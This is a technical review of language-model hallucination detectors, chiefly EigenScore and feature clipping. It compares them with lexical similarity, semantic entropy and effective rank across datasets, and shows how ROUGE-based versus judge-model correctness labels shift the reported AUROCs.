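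They repeated the test on two models that were newer at the time, LLaMA2-7B and Falcon-7B. On CoQA with the similarity label, EigenScore beat lexical similarity by 4.2 points for LLaMA2-7B and 6.0 points for Falcon-7B. On NQ with the ROUGE-L label, the leads were only 0.8 and 0.3 points.

### Why short answers remove the advantage

Chen and colleagues attribute the TriviaQA result to the shortness of its answers. When an answer is a single token, its perplexity gives the model's probability for that token exactly, while ten samples can only estimate it by counting. In the earlier example, an answer with probability 0.8 appeared in all ten samples about 55% of the time at temperature 0.5. Two questions on which the model is equally unsure could therefore have the same perplexity but different EigenScores, −2.63 if all the samples agree and about −2.4 if one of them differs.

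Lexical similarity also loses little information on such questions. Two one-word answers have a ROUGE-L of either 0 or 1, so the average over pairs is the share of pairs that match. EigenScore depends mainly on how many different words appear. Both scores therefore summarise how often each answer appears, so the embeddings can add little.

In longer answers, perplexity averages the few tokens that carry the answer with many that any fluent model would predict, and ROUGE-L gives credit for shared filler words. EigenScore depends less on the number of strings and more on the angles between embeddings. This is consistent with EigenScore's larger leads on CoQA and SQuAD.

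CoQA and SQuAD also differ from the other datasets in supplying a passage, though, and a model that misreads a passage may behave differently from one that lacks a fact. Comparing short and long answers within one dataset would separate the effect of answer length from that of the passage, but Chen and colleagues only compare whole datasets.

EigenScore fares slightly better on TriviaQA under their second measure, the Pearson correlation between a score and the graded similarity of the answer to the reference, which uses no cut-off between right and wrong. For LLaMA-7B, EigenScore reaches 57.4%, lexical similarity 55.6% and perplexity 54.4%. Pearson correlation measures how close the relation is to a straight line, so it depends on the scale of a score as well as on how it ranks answers. Taking the exponential of perplexity or EigenScore would change the correlation but not the AUROC.

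### The lead without clipping

The main table favours EigenScore in that its figures for EigenScore include feature clipping, while those for the other scores do not. A second table, covering two models and two datasets, shows this. For LLaMA-7B on CoQA, EigenScore has an AUROC of 79.3 without clipping and 80.4 with it, and the main table uses 80.4. Lexical similarity has 74.8 without clipping and 76.6 with it, but the main table uses 74.8.

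Clipping changes the answers the model writes, so any score computed from those answers can benefit. The table below gives EigenScore's lead over lexical similarity, in points, under each treatment.

| Model and dataset | Only EigenScore clipped | Neither clipped | Both clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, CoQA | 5.6 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| LLaMA-7B, NQ | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| OPT-6.7B, CoQA | 5.3 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
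| OPT-6.7B, NQ | 6.4 | 5.6 | 5.5 |

About a fifth of EigenScore's lead over lexical similarity for LLaMA-7B in the main table comes from applying clipping only to EigenScore. The lead is smallest when both scores use clipping, because clipping improved lexical similarity slightly more in all four cases. The log-determinant still has a real advantage on CoQA when both are clipped. The two-point lead for LLaMA-7B on NQ, measured on 3,610 questions, is weaker evidence of an advantage.

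Chen and colleagues give no results for EigenScore without clipping on SQuAD, TriviaQA or LLaMA-13B. In the four cases they do report, clipping improved EigenScore's results by between 0.6 and 1.2 points. If the gain was similar on TriviaQA, EigenScore without clipping would rank slightly below lexical similarity on that dataset for both LLaMA models.

### Stricter labels give larger leads

The lead also depends on how strict the correctness label is. Chen and colleagues varied the threshold for LLaMA-7B on CoQA, and in a separate test accepted only exact matches to the reference. These comparisons again use clipping for EigenScore but not for lexical similarity.

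| An answer counts as right if | Lexical similarity | EigenScore | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L is above 0.3 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 0.6 |
| ROUGE-L is above 0.5 | 77.8 | 80.8 | 3.0 |
| ROUGE-L is above 0.7 | 79.3 | 83.5 | 4.2 |
| it matches exactly | 76.1 | 83.0 | 6.9 |
| embedding similarity is above 0.7 | 72.8 | 75.9 | 3.1 |
| embedding similarity is above 0.8 | 73.9 | 77.2 | 3.3 |
| embedding similarity is above 0.9 | 74.8 | 80.4 | 5.6 |

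The first row uses the threshold that Kuhn and colleagues chose for semantic entropy. With that label, EigenScore leads by 0.6 points, less than the 1.1 points that clipping added to it on the same dataset with the similarity label. EigenScore may therefore have no lead on this label if clipping is applied to both scores or to neither.

Chen and colleagues conclude that detection works better under a rigorous correctness measure. Loose measures label some wrong answers as correct, such as "in the small intestine" for "in the duodenum", and penalize a detector that rightly flags them. A stricter threshold corrects some of these labels.

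But strict labels can reject correct answers, and this may favor EigenScore. Suppose the reference answer is "1969". The correct answers "in 1969" and "around the year 1969" have ROUGE-L scores of 0.67 and 0.4. A threshold of 0.3 accepts both, 0.5 rejects the longer one, and 0.7 rejects both. A model that varies its wording from sample to sample is more likely to give a main answer that a strict label rejects. The same variation raises EigenScore by nearly a full step per new string, as the eigenvalues in the appendix showed, while lexical similarity counts the shared word as partial agreement. EigenScore and exact matching thus both tend to treat paraphrases as different answers, so some of the errors that EigenScore finds under strict labels may be correct answers in unexpected words.

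When the test for a correct answer changes from a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.7 to exact matching, lexical similarity loses 3.2 points and EigenScore only 0.5, which fits this second explanation. It doesn't prove it, because exact matching also rejects some wrong answers that ROUGE-L accepts. Deciding between the explanations requires labels that don't depend on wording, from people or from a capable judging model, and the 2024 study used neither.

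Exact matching also widened EigenScore's lead on NQ with LLaMA-7B, from 2.7 points with the similarity label to 4.3. On TriviaQA's short answers, EigenScore scored 82.4 with exact matching, the label most favourable to it. This was above lexical similarity (81.8) but still below length-normalised entropy (83.4).

### Layer, token and temperature

Chen and colleagues also compared embeddings from different layers of LLaMA-7B on CoQA. Layers near the middle gave the best AUROC, while the shallow and last layers did much worse. Using the last layer's embedding, which is the easiest to access, would therefore lose much of the benefit.

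They also report that the last token's hidden state works better than the average over all tokens, and suggest that it retains more information about truthfulness. But their figure compares the last token at layer 17, near the middle, with an average taken at the last layer. The last token also does badly at the last layers, so the layer alone could account for the difference. A fair test would average the tokens at layer 17.

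Both EigenScore and lexical similarity performed much worse at temperatures above 1, and Chen and colleagues recommend a value between 0.1 and 1. At high temperatures a model rewords or changes even the answers it knows, so most questions probably produce close to ten different strings, and a score that rises with the number of strings is no longer useful for distinguishing between questions. Changing the number of most likely tokens the program could sample from had little effect. EigenScore kept its lead on NQ when Chen and colleagues varied the number of samples from 5 to 40.

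A fifth set of questions, TruthfulQA, tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. For this set, the paper reports accuracy at the best threshold instead of AUROC. With 5, 20 and 50 example questions in the prompt, EigenScore classified 76.7%, 79.5% and 81.3% of answers correctly, compared with 73.6%, 77.9% and 73.6% for lexical similarity. EigenScore's 7.7-point lead at 50 examples is mostly due to lexical similarity falling back to its accuracy at 5 examples, which the paper does not explain. A method that trained 1,024 classifiers on TruthfulQA itself reached 83.3%.

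### The comparison with semantic entropy

Chen and colleagues compare EigenScore with semantic entropy in an appendix rather than the main table, and only on CoQA. The table below shows those figures alongside EigenScore's results from the main table.

| Model and label | Semantic entropy | EigenScore, appendix | EigenScore, main table |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, similarity | 64.9 | 71.2 | 80.4 |
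| LLaMA-7B, ROUGE-L | 68.2 | 75.7 | 80.8 |
| LLaMA-13B, similarity | 65.3 | 72.8 | 79.5 |
| LLaMA-13B, ROUGE-L | 66.7 | 79.8 | 80.4 |
| OPT-6.7B, similarity | 63.1 | 71.9 | 76.5 |
| OPT-6.7B, ROUGE-L | 71.7 | 77.5 | 77.5 |

EigenScore is ahead of semantic entropy by 5.8 to 13.1 points. However, Chen and colleagues did not compute semantic entropy on their own samples, but copied the results from Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), whose paper *Shifting Attention to Relevance* proposes giving more weight to the tokens that carry an answer's meaning. They also seem to have made a slip, too small to matter, by copying one number from the wrong column. For LLaMA-7B with the similarity label, they report 64.9 for semantic entropy, but Duan and colleagues give 64.5 and list 64.9 for length-normalised entropy.

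The number of samples explains only part of the drop in EigenScore's own results. To match Duan and colleagues, the appendix uses five samples for the LLaMA models, but it keeps ten for OPT-6.7B. For that model, the AUROC with the ROUGE-L label is 77.5 in both the main text and the appendix, while the AUROC with the similarity label falls from 76.5 to 71.9, which suggests that the similarity label changed. Duan and colleagues used a different sentence-embedding model and accepted any similarity above 0.5, and EigenScore does worse when the label is more lenient. Chen and colleagues probably adopted that label for the appendix without mentioning it. If so, they at least judged answers consistently across the comparison.

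It is not consistent in the answers themselves. Both papers tested lexical similarity and length-normalised entropy on the same 7,983 CoQA questions and ROUGE-L threshold (0.5), so readers can check whether their numbers agree.

| Model and score | Duan and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B, lexical similarity | 54.2 | 74.0 |
| OPT-6.7B, length-normalised entropy | 72.3 | 65.4 |
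| LLaMA-7B, lexical similarity | 48.8 | 77.8 |
| LLaMA-7B, length-normalised entropy | 68.1 | 73.6 |

Lexical similarity performs close to chance in one paper and is a strong baseline in the other. For OPT-6.7B, both groups drew ten samples at temperature 0.5, so neither setting explains the 20-point difference. It might come from the prompts, how answers were trimmed, or the restriction to the five most likely tokens. Computing a score on one paper's samples instead of the other's can raise or lower its AUROC by as much as the reported gap between EigenScore and semantic entropy, so the appendix cannot establish that EigenScore is the better score.

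Comparisons within each paper provide indirect evidence. Duan and colleagues found that grouping answers by meaning made almost no difference on CoQA. Semantic entropy scored 68.2 for LLaMA-7B and 71.7 for OPT-6.7B, while length-normalised entropy scored 68.1 and 72.3. EigenScore beats length-normalised entropy by 7.2 and 12.1 points on the same models in Chen and colleagues' main table. If grouping would have helped as little on their samples, EigenScore would have easily beaten semantic entropy on CoQA. But the two sets of samples evidently differ a great deal, and grouping might help more on one than on the other.

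The same reasoning gives the opposite result on TriviaQA, which the appendix leaves out. Duan and colleagues report 81.4 for semantic entropy and 78.8 for length-normalised entropy on TriviaQA with LLaMA-7B, so grouping added 2.6 points. EigenScore was 0.3 points below length-normalised entropy in the corresponding test, even with clipping.

In the appendix, Chen and colleagues did run one other method on their own samples, a version of SelfCheckGPT that compares answers using vectors from a separate language model. EigenScore beat it on CoQA by 1.7 to 4.7 points, depending on the model and label. This result supports their case for using the model's own hidden states better than the semantic entropy figures do, although EigenScore and this version of SelfCheckGPT also differ in how they turn the vectors into a score.

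## Whether feature clipping exposes confident errors

An answer that the model repeats ten times gets about the lowest EigenScore possible, so a false one passes as correct. Chen and colleagues proposed feature clipping to expose such errors. Clipping limits extreme activations (coordinates of a hidden state) near the top of the network while the model generates. This should make the model less certain, so that it gives different answers instead of repeating the same error, and EigenScore can detect the variation. Clipping raised AUROC by about a point in their experiments, but they never measured its effect on unanimous errors separately, and the examples they print are weak evidence that it exposes them.

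### The origin in image recognition

Chen and colleagues cite several methods for image classifiers as their inspiration. The earliest is *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021). Image classifiers often give confident predictions for photographs that belong to none of the categories they were trained on. Sun and colleagues looked for the cause in ResNet-50, a network trained on the thousand categories of ImageNet. In the penultimate layer, which feeds the output directly, the average activation for familiar images was nearly the same from neuron to neuron. For nature photographs outside the training categories, it varied much more, and some neurons had sharp positive peaks.

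The classifier computes each category's logit as a weighted sum of these activations, so a few large ones can produce a confident prediction. With a weight of 2, an activation of 5 adds 10 to the logit, and capping the activation at 1 reduces that to 2. ReAct replaces each activation h with min(h, c), where c is the 90th percentile of activations on familiar images. Unfamiliar images produce more activations far above c, so clipping reduces the classifier's confidence more on them than on familiar images.

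Sun and colleagues tested the cap with the energy score, which treats low overall logits as a sign of an unfamiliar image. The cap raised the AUROC, averaged over four collections of unfamiliar images, from 86.2 to 93.0, while the network's accuracy on familiar images fell from 75.1% to 73.8%. The gain depended heavily on the choice of cap. Setting it at the 65th percentile lowered the AUROC to 74.1, far below the result with no cap.

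Chen and colleagues plotted activations in the penultimate layer of LLaMA-7B and saw many extreme values there too. They inferred that these values make overconfident, repeated answers more likely. One plot shows the activations of a randomly chosen token, and the other shows those of a randomly chosen neuron over many tokens. Neither compares right answers with wrong ones. ReAct works because capping reduces activations by different amounts for familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If clipping reduced the model's confidence in right and wrong answers equally, it would not make errors easier to find.

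### The clipping procedure

The program keeps a memory bank with the penultimate-layer hidden states of 3,000 recent tokens, adding new ones and discarding old ones as it works through the questions. For each neuron it looks up that neuron's 3,000 stored activations and sets two thresholds, h_min and h_max, which cut off the lowest 0.2% and the highest 0.2%. That is about six values in each tail. When the model processes a new token, the program applies this function to every neuron:

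FC(h) = h_min if h < h_min; h if h_min ≤ h ≤ h_max; h_max if h > h_max

For a neuron with thresholds of −1.5 and 2.0, an activation of 3.1 becomes 2.0 and an activation of 0.7 stays the same. Clipping has to work in both directions because a language model's hidden states contain both large negative and large positive values, whereas the activations that ReAct caps are never negative.

Chen and colleagues justify the 0.2% figure by the three-sigma rule, under which a normally distributed quantity lies more than three standard deviations from its mean about 0.3% of the time. Their cutoff applies to each tail, so the two tails together make up 0.4%. LLaMA-7B has 4,096 neurons in the layer, so the program clips about 16 of them per token on average, as long as new tokens resemble the stored ones. It would clip about as many in a model that was never overconfident, because the thresholds are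 percentiles of the model's own activations.

ReAct sets its cap using images known to be familiar. The memory bank has no such reference set and mixes tokens from right and wrong answers. The thresholds also depend on which questions came before. If each question's ten answers average five tokens, the bank's 3,000 tokens cover the last 60 questions. The same question could therefore get somewhat different samples if it appeared elsewhere in the list, even with the same random seed.

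### Clipping acts only through the tokens the model writes

EigenScore takes its embeddings from around the middle of LLaMA-7B's 32 layers, while clipping changes the second-to-last layer. The clipped vector goes into the last layer, where later tokens can also attend to it, and then into the logits. A hidden state at the middle layer depends only on the tokens so far and the layers beneath it, so clipping can affect it only by changing which tokens are sampled.

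Clipping can therefore change EigenScore only by changing which tokens the program samples. The lexical similarity results confirm that clipping changes the text, since that score uses only the words of the answers and still improved. Length-normalised entropy can change even when the text stays the same, because clipping alters the token probabilities that it averages.

Raising the temperature also makes samples more varied, without changing the hidden states of a given text. But the most likely token stays the most likely, whereas clipping can change the order. LLaMA rescales its final hidden state to a standard size before computing the logits, so cutting one large coordinate enlarges the others. For example, if we ignore what the last layer adds, the vector (10, 1, 1, 1) becomes (1.97, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20) when rescaled so that its squares average 1. If clipping first cuts the 10 to 3, the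 result is (1.73, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58). The three small coordinates have almost tripled, so a token that depends on them may become more likely than the one that depended on the large coordinate.

To test whether this difference from temperature helps to detect errors, one could raise the temperature without clipping until the samples contained as many distinct answers, on average, as the clipped samples do. If clipping still gave a higher AUROC, it would be disrupting consistent wrong answers more often than consistent right ones, by a wider margin than a higher temperature does. If the two did equally well, users could raise the temperature instead of modifying the network. Chen and colleagues varied the temperature in a separate experiment but did not make this comparison.

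### The measured gains

They tested clipping on two models and two datasets. The table gives AUROCs with the similarity label, without clipping and then with it.

| Score | LLaMA-7B, CoQA | LLaMA-7B, NQ | OPT-6.7B, CoQA | OPT-6.7B, NQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised entropy | 68.7 → 70.0 | 72.8 → 73.4 | 61.4 → 62.6 | 74.0 → 74.8 |
| Lexical similarity | 74.8 → 76.6 | 73.8 → 74.8 | 71.2 → 72.6 | 71.5 → 72.4 |
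| EigenScore | 79.3 → 80.4 | 75.9 → 76.5 | 75.3 → 76.5 | 77.1 → 77.9 |

All twelve figures rise with feature clipping. The largest gain is 1.8 points, for lexical similarity on CoQA with LLaMA-7B. Lexical similarity gains more than EigenScore in every case, so the gains from clipping are no reason to prefer the log-determinant.

The twelve gains are not fully independent. If the three scores used the same samples in each column, as in the main experiment, a lucky set of samples would have raised all three. That leaves effectively four comparisons, and if clipping had no effect, all four would still go up one time in sixteen. The gains of 0.6 and 0.8 points on NQ are about as large as the standard error of a single AUROC on that dataset. The gains are larger on CoQA, which has more than twice as many questions, so clipping most likely has a small but real effect.

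The results also depend on where the thresholds come from. With LLaMA-7B, Chen and colleagues tried two alternatives to the memory bank. One set the thresholds from the current input alone, and the other computed them in advance from a batch of inputs.

| Source of the thresholds | EigenScore on CoQA | EigenScore on NQ |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 79.3 | 75.9 |
| Current input | 78.1 | 74.8 |
| Batch computed in advance | 79.9 | 75.3 |
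| Memory bank | 80.4 | 76.5 |

Clipping with thresholds from the current input makes EigenScore perform worse on both datasets. With precomputed thresholds, it gains 0.6 points on CoQA and loses 0.6 on NQ. Only the memory bank helps on both. Chen and colleagues describe it as slightly better than the alternatives and suggest that activation distributions differ between datasets. But their discussion of the variants does not mention the unclipped results, which are better than half of the clipped results in the table.

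If extreme activations were a stable cause of repeated errors, clipping them should help across a range of reasonable thresholds. In ReAct, every cap that Sun and colleagues tried between the 80th and 99th percentiles did better than no cap. Chen and colleagues report only one percentage for a language model, 0.2%, so it is unclear whether 0.1% or 1% would help or hurt. They also don't describe a separate set of questions for choosing among the three ways of setting thresholds. Choosing the best of three on the test questions tends to exaggerate the gain, but the bank led on both datasets, so this is less likely to explain the whole gain.

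Clipping might also make the model's answers less accurate, and Chen and colleagues don't compare accuracy with and without it. A user could avoid this by taking the main answer from the unmodified model and clipping only while drawing the ten samples. Sun and colleagues suggest a similar approach for images, using the capped activations to check whether an image is familiar and, if it is, the original activations to classify it.

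### Three answers before and after clipping

The appendix to *INSIDE* shows how clipping changed the sampled answers to three questions. Without clipping, all or nearly all of the samples for each question agreed. Chen and colleagues conclude that "some self-consistent hallucinations are finally identified". The threshold for flagging an answer is again −1.74.

| Question | Reference answer | Samples before | Samples after | EigenScore |
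|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sang on "The Great Gig in the Sky" | Clare Torry | 10 × Freddie Mercury | 9 × Freddie Mercury, 1 × Claire Torry | −2.63 → −2.38 |
| Top five wine-producing states | Washington | 10 × California | 5 × California, 2 × Washington, 2 × New York, 1 × Michigan | −2.42 → −1.32 |
| "Who are you" in *Assassin's Creed 4* | third-person perspective | 10 × Edward Kenway | 4 × Edward Kenway, 4 × Connor, 2 × others | −2.67 → −1.68 |

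The first question is the only clear case of a false answer, and clipping fails to expose it. With clipping, one sample names the right singer, Torry, but the score stays well below the threshold. That sample may be due to chance rather than clipping. If the unclipped model named Torry 5% of the time, ten samples would all miss the name in about 60% of attempts.

After clipping, the score flags the answers to the other two questions, but probably neither was an error. The player controls Edward Kenway in *Assassin's Creed 4*, but the reference answer describes the camera angle, so the similarity label marks the correct name as wrong. Clipping replaced that name with others such as Connor and Ezio, heroes of earlier games in the series, and the score then rejected the correct answer, which counts as a success in the table of AUROCs.

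The wine question asks for five states, and California belongs on any such list, but the reference answer names only Washington. When the clipped model answers California in one sample and Washington or New York in another, it may be naming different members of the same list. As with other questions that have several defensible answers, this disagreement isn't evidence that California is wrong.

The jump in the score for this question is also partly an artefact. The five printed strings in the clipped samples gave nine eigenvalues above 0.001. Resetting the four smallest to 0.001 would lower the score from −1.32 to about −1.72, barely above the threshold.

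The Kenway example shows that clipping can have a strong effect. Before clipping, the length-normalised entropy was 0.002, so the model gave the tokens of its answer an average probability of over 99%. After clipping, only four samples in ten gave that answer. If the choice of name depended on a single token with a probability of 99%, and the other four tokens that the program could draw shared the remaining 1% equally, temperature alone would have to rise from 0.5 to about 3 to bring the first token down to 40%. EigenScore performs much worse at temperatures above 1. So for some questions clipping apparently changes the answers more than a usable change of temperature could, though in this example it moved most samples away from a correct answer.

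### Outlier counts and repeated answers

To support the claim that extreme activations cause repeated errors, Chen and colleagues counted these activations for four questions. The questions about Freddie Mercury and California averaged 15 and 13, and the samples for each were almost identical. A question about the number of seasons of the television series *Rules of Engagement* averaged 2, and one about where the first Persian Gulf War took place averaged 3. The samples for these two questions disagreed, with scores of about −1.6.

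The contrast is large, but four hand-picked questions cannot establish a general link. One of the four labels is also questionable. The model's main answer about the Gulf War was Kuwait, and the paper marks it wrong because the reference answer is Israel.

The counts are also hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues do not define an outlier in this comparison. If they counted activations beyond the clipping thresholds, LLaMA-7B tokens would average about 16 by construction. Counts of 15 and 13 would then be ordinary, and counts of 2 and 3 would be unusually low.

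A more basic gap is that outliers were not counted for a correct answer that the model repeats. The model also gave "electors", the answer about the German princes, ten times out of ten. To make one token nearly certain, a model has to give it a much higher logit than every other token. Large activations are one way to do this, so they might accompany confidence whether or not the answer is true. If "electors" has as many outliers as "freddie mercury", extreme activations are a sign of confidence, and clipping would be no more likely to break up errors than correct answers.

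### Measuring the effect on unanimous answers

The average gain of a point doesn't show whether clipping works in the cases for which Chen and colleagues designed it. To find out, one could take only the questions on which all ten unclipped samples agree. EigenScore is almost the same for all of them, so treat them as tied, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Now clip and sample again. Let a be the share of the wrong answers that break up into different ones, and b the share of the right answers that do. If the score only registers whether the samples still agree, a wrong answer outranks a right one with probability a(1 − b), and the two tie with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Counting ties as half, the AUROC is

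a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = ½ + (a − b)/2

Clipping helps on these questions only if it makes a larger share of the unanimous wrong answers than of the unanimous right ones lose their agreement across samples. If it did this to 30% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, the AUROC would rise from 0.5 to 0.6. That would be useful because sampling otherwise provides almost no information on these questions, but 70% of the errors would still go undetected.

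The published averages could hide such an effect. If the model is unanimous on 20% of the questions it gets wrong and 60% of those it gets right, then it is unanimous on both questions in 12% of all pairs of one wrong and one right answer. Raising the AUROC in those pairs by 0.1 would add 1.2 points to the overall figure, if the other pairs stayed the same. Chen and colleagues measured gains of about this size for EigenScore. But clipping could equally have produced them by adding variety on questions where the samples already disagreed, without exposing any unanimous errors. Anyone with both sets of samples can count a and b, and reporting them for each dataset would distinguish the two possibilities.

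### Clipping in later work

Researchers who use EigenScore from a software library may not be using clipping. In LM-Polygraph, the score takes stored answer embeddings as input and its only setting is α, so a user who wants clipping would have to add it earlier, when the model generates its answers. With ordinary samples the library computes the unclipped score, so its results should be compared with the unclipped figures, not the main results of the 2024 paper.

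In *Logical Consistency as a Bridge*, Mi, Sheng and colleagues (2026) compare their detector with others, including EigenScore. They write that detectors based on signals inside the model often miss errors made with high confidence. They support this general criticism with citations, not with a test of clipping.

In their own method, Mi and colleagues train one classifier to predict from internal signals, such as hidden states, whether an answer is true. They also ask the model whether its answer is correct and train a second classifier to predict whether that verdict is reliable. If the model rejects its answer but the second classifier predicts that the rejection is unreliable, the answer is probably right. Training pushes the two classifiers towards predictions that are consistent in this sense. Afterwards, only the first classifier is run. Because it doesn't depend on making the model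 disagree with itself, it could in principle detect an error that the model would repeat in every sample. But the method needs answers already labelled right or wrong, with 70% of each dataset used for training, whereas clipping and EigenScore need labels only to set a threshold.

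## Independent comparisons with semantic entropy

Chen and colleagues copied their semantic entropy figures from another paper, so they never compared the two scores on the same answers. Other groups have since done so, in two papers from 2025 and two from 2026. Which score does better depends largely on how the researchers decide which answers are wrong. When they judge answers by word overlap, EigenScore ties with semantic entropy or leads by a few points of AUROC (again given as a percentage). In the one study that relabelled the same answers with a judging model, semantic entropy led by five to ten points under the new labels.

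### A near tie under word-overlap labels

In *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used EigenScore and semantic entropy as baselines for their own method. They tested Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-2-13B-chat and Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ and BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. They sampled ten answers per question at temperature 1 and counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L with the reference was at least 0.5. They computed EigenScore as in the 2024 paper but do not mention feature clipping.

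The table gives the average over the four datasets. It includes effective rank (the new method) and the version of semantic entropy that only counts answers.

| Model | EigenScore | Semantic entropy | Counted semantic entropy | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 76.2 | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 75.2 | 75.0 | 74.7 | 75.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.1 | 77.4 | 77.5 | 77.7 |

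EigenScore beats standard semantic entropy in seven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, loses in four and ties in one. On average, it leads by less than 0.1 points.

Wang and colleagues give no margins of error, but they repeated the comparison with 15 and 20 samples, which gives a rough idea of the noise. On TriviaQA with the 13B model, EigenScore is 0.5 points behind with 10 samples, 0.8 ahead with 15 and 1.8 behind with 20. There is no obvious reason for a real advantage to reverse twice as samples are added, so a gap of about a point on one dataset is weak evidence that either method is better.

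A few gaps appeared every time. EigenScore led on BioASQ with the 13B model by 1.1 to 2.3 points, and it trailed on SQuAD with both the 13B model (by 0.6 to 1.2 points) and Mistral (by 1.2 to 1.6). These may be real differences between the scores, but they roughly cancel out in the averages.

The choice of temperature does not explain the tie either. With Mistral at 0.5, the setting Chen and colleagues used, EigenScore averages 76.8 and semantic entropy 76.0. At 0.1, semantic entropy leads by 2.8 points, 67.4 to 64.6. The counted version reaches only 65.4 there, so most of that lead seems to come from token probabilities, which makes sense because the samples nearly always agree at such a low temperature.

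### Effective rank

The new method keeps EigenScore's answer embeddings and changes the measure of spread. Put the K embeddings side by side as the columns of a matrix and take its singular values σ₁, …, σ_K. (Their squares are the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix of the uncentred embeddings.) Divide each by their sum, so that the results add up to one, then take the entropy and exponentiate it:

pᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ  effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

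The effective rank is 1 if all the embeddings point the same way, because only one singular value is then above zero, and K if they are perpendicular and equally long. It varies smoothly between these extremes and needs no α. For example, when asked what became an official language of Canada in 1969, Llama-2-7B answered "french", "Quebec" and "constitution". The singular values were 60.3, 41.6 and 24.3, or 48%, 33% and 19% of their sum. The entropy of these shares is 1.036, so the effective rank is e^1.036, or about 2.82.

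Wang and colleagues interpret the effective rank as the "effective number of distinct semantic categories", but their own examples suggest that it also counts differences in wording. When asked who the temple of Vesta was built for, Mistral answered either "Vesta" or "the goddess vesta". These answers mean the same thing, but their effective rank was 1.71, out of a maximum of 2 for two embeddings.

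Effective rank beats EigenScore in eleven of the twelve combinations, but its average lead per model is only 0.2 to 0.6 points. The consistency suggests a real improvement, though one too small to matter much to a user. With Llama-2-7B, the average was almost the same using embeddings from the last layer (76.3) as from the middle layer (76.4). Chen and colleagues had found that the log-determinant did much worse with the last layer.

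The examples also show how a fixed α can behave differently from one model to the next. The paper prints EigenScores as sums of natural logarithms. Converted to the original scale, the scores for Llama-2-7B are −2.68 for a unanimous answer and −2.23 for each of two questions that drew three different strings. The score rises by a little over 0.2 per new string, as in the 2024 appendix. With Mistral, a unanimous answer scores −2.82, the two wordings of "Vesta" score −2.70, and a question that drew five different answers scores −2.66, so the score hardly separates two wordings of a correct answer from five different answers. This could happen if α were large relative to the embeddings as the program scaled them for Mistral. These few examples can't show whether this lowered EigenScore's AUROC.

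### The same answers with a judging model

In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) asked whether ROUGE labels had misled researchers about which detectors work. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 on 3,610 questions from NQ, 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD. They told the models to answer "as briefly as possible" and supplied no passage, so the models had to answer even SQuAD questions from memory. They drew ten samples at temperature 1 and scored them against another answer drawn at temperature 0.1.

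Each of these further answers got two labels. The first was "correct" if the answer's ROUGE-L with the reference exceeded 0.3. For the second, GPT-4o-mini compared the answer with the reference and classified it as correct, incorrect or a refusal, with refusals counted as incorrect. The detectors' scores are the same under both, so any difference in AUROC between the two comes from the labels.

| Model and questions | ROUGE-L: EigenScore | ROUGE-L: semantic entropy | Judge: EigenScore | Judge: semantic entropy |
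|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NQ | 81.6 | 77.8 | 68.6 | 74.2 |
| Llama, SQuAD | 72.0 | 70.7 | 63.8 | 70.5 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 75.2 | 76.9 | 73.4 | 83.2 |
| Llama, average | 76.3 | 75.1 | 68.6 | 76.0 |
| Mistral, NQ | 87.3 | 83.6 | 66.9 | 72.9 |
| Mistral, SQuAD | 80.3 | 78.4 | 64.8 | 70.1 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 77.5 | 72.6 | 65.2 | 70.7 |
| Mistral, average | 81.7 | 78.2 | 65.6 | 71.2 |

EigenScore leads in five of the six comparisons when ROUGE-L labels the answers and in none when the judge does. Switching from ROUGE-L to the judge lowers its average by 7.7 points for Llama and 16.1 for Mistral. Semantic entropy gains 0.9 points for Llama and loses 7.0 for Mistral, so the change of label affects it much less.

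The paper reports these falls as percentages, which look larger than the differences in points. EigenScore's AUROC on NQ with Mistral fell 20.4 points, from 87.3 to 66.9. The paper reports this as a 30.4% drop, which comes from dividing the difference by the lower figure.

Janiak and colleagues also tried a version of effective rank that uses eigenvalues instead of singular values and takes hidden states from the final layer. It averaged 76.5 for both models under ROUGE-L, but only 63.8 and 61.1 under the judge. They call this a negative result and an example of how ROUGE can mislead detector developers. The version from Wang's group has still not been tested with judged labels, and this result doesn't settle how it would do.

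EigenScore compares better with semantic entropy on the paper's second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of the flagged answers are wrong as the threshold varies. With the judge's labels, EigenScore and semantic entropy nearly tie, at 68.4 and 68.6 for Llama and 68.2 and 68.5 for Mistral. But the near tie is weak evidence, because some of the figures on this measure are hard to reconcile with the AUROCs. In one TriviaQA test with Llama, semantic entropy has an AUROC of 84.9 and scores 50.6 on the second measure, while effective rank has an AUROC of 63.8 and scores 73.7.

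### Example answers narrow the gap

The results above come from prompts without examples. In a second run, the prompt included five questions with very short answers, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. This brought the two labels closer together.

| Model | ROUGE-L: EigenScore | ROUGE-L: semantic entropy | Judge: EigenScore | Judge: semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, average | 76.1 | 74.2 | 74.6 | 77.3 |
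| Mistral, average | 76.0 | 75.0 | 69.4 | 73.2 |

Under the judge, semantic entropy's lead over EigenScore shrinks from 7.4 points to 2.7 for Llama and from 5.6 to 3.8 for Mistral. EigenScore scores higher in one of the six comparisons, NQ with Llama, by 1.4 points.

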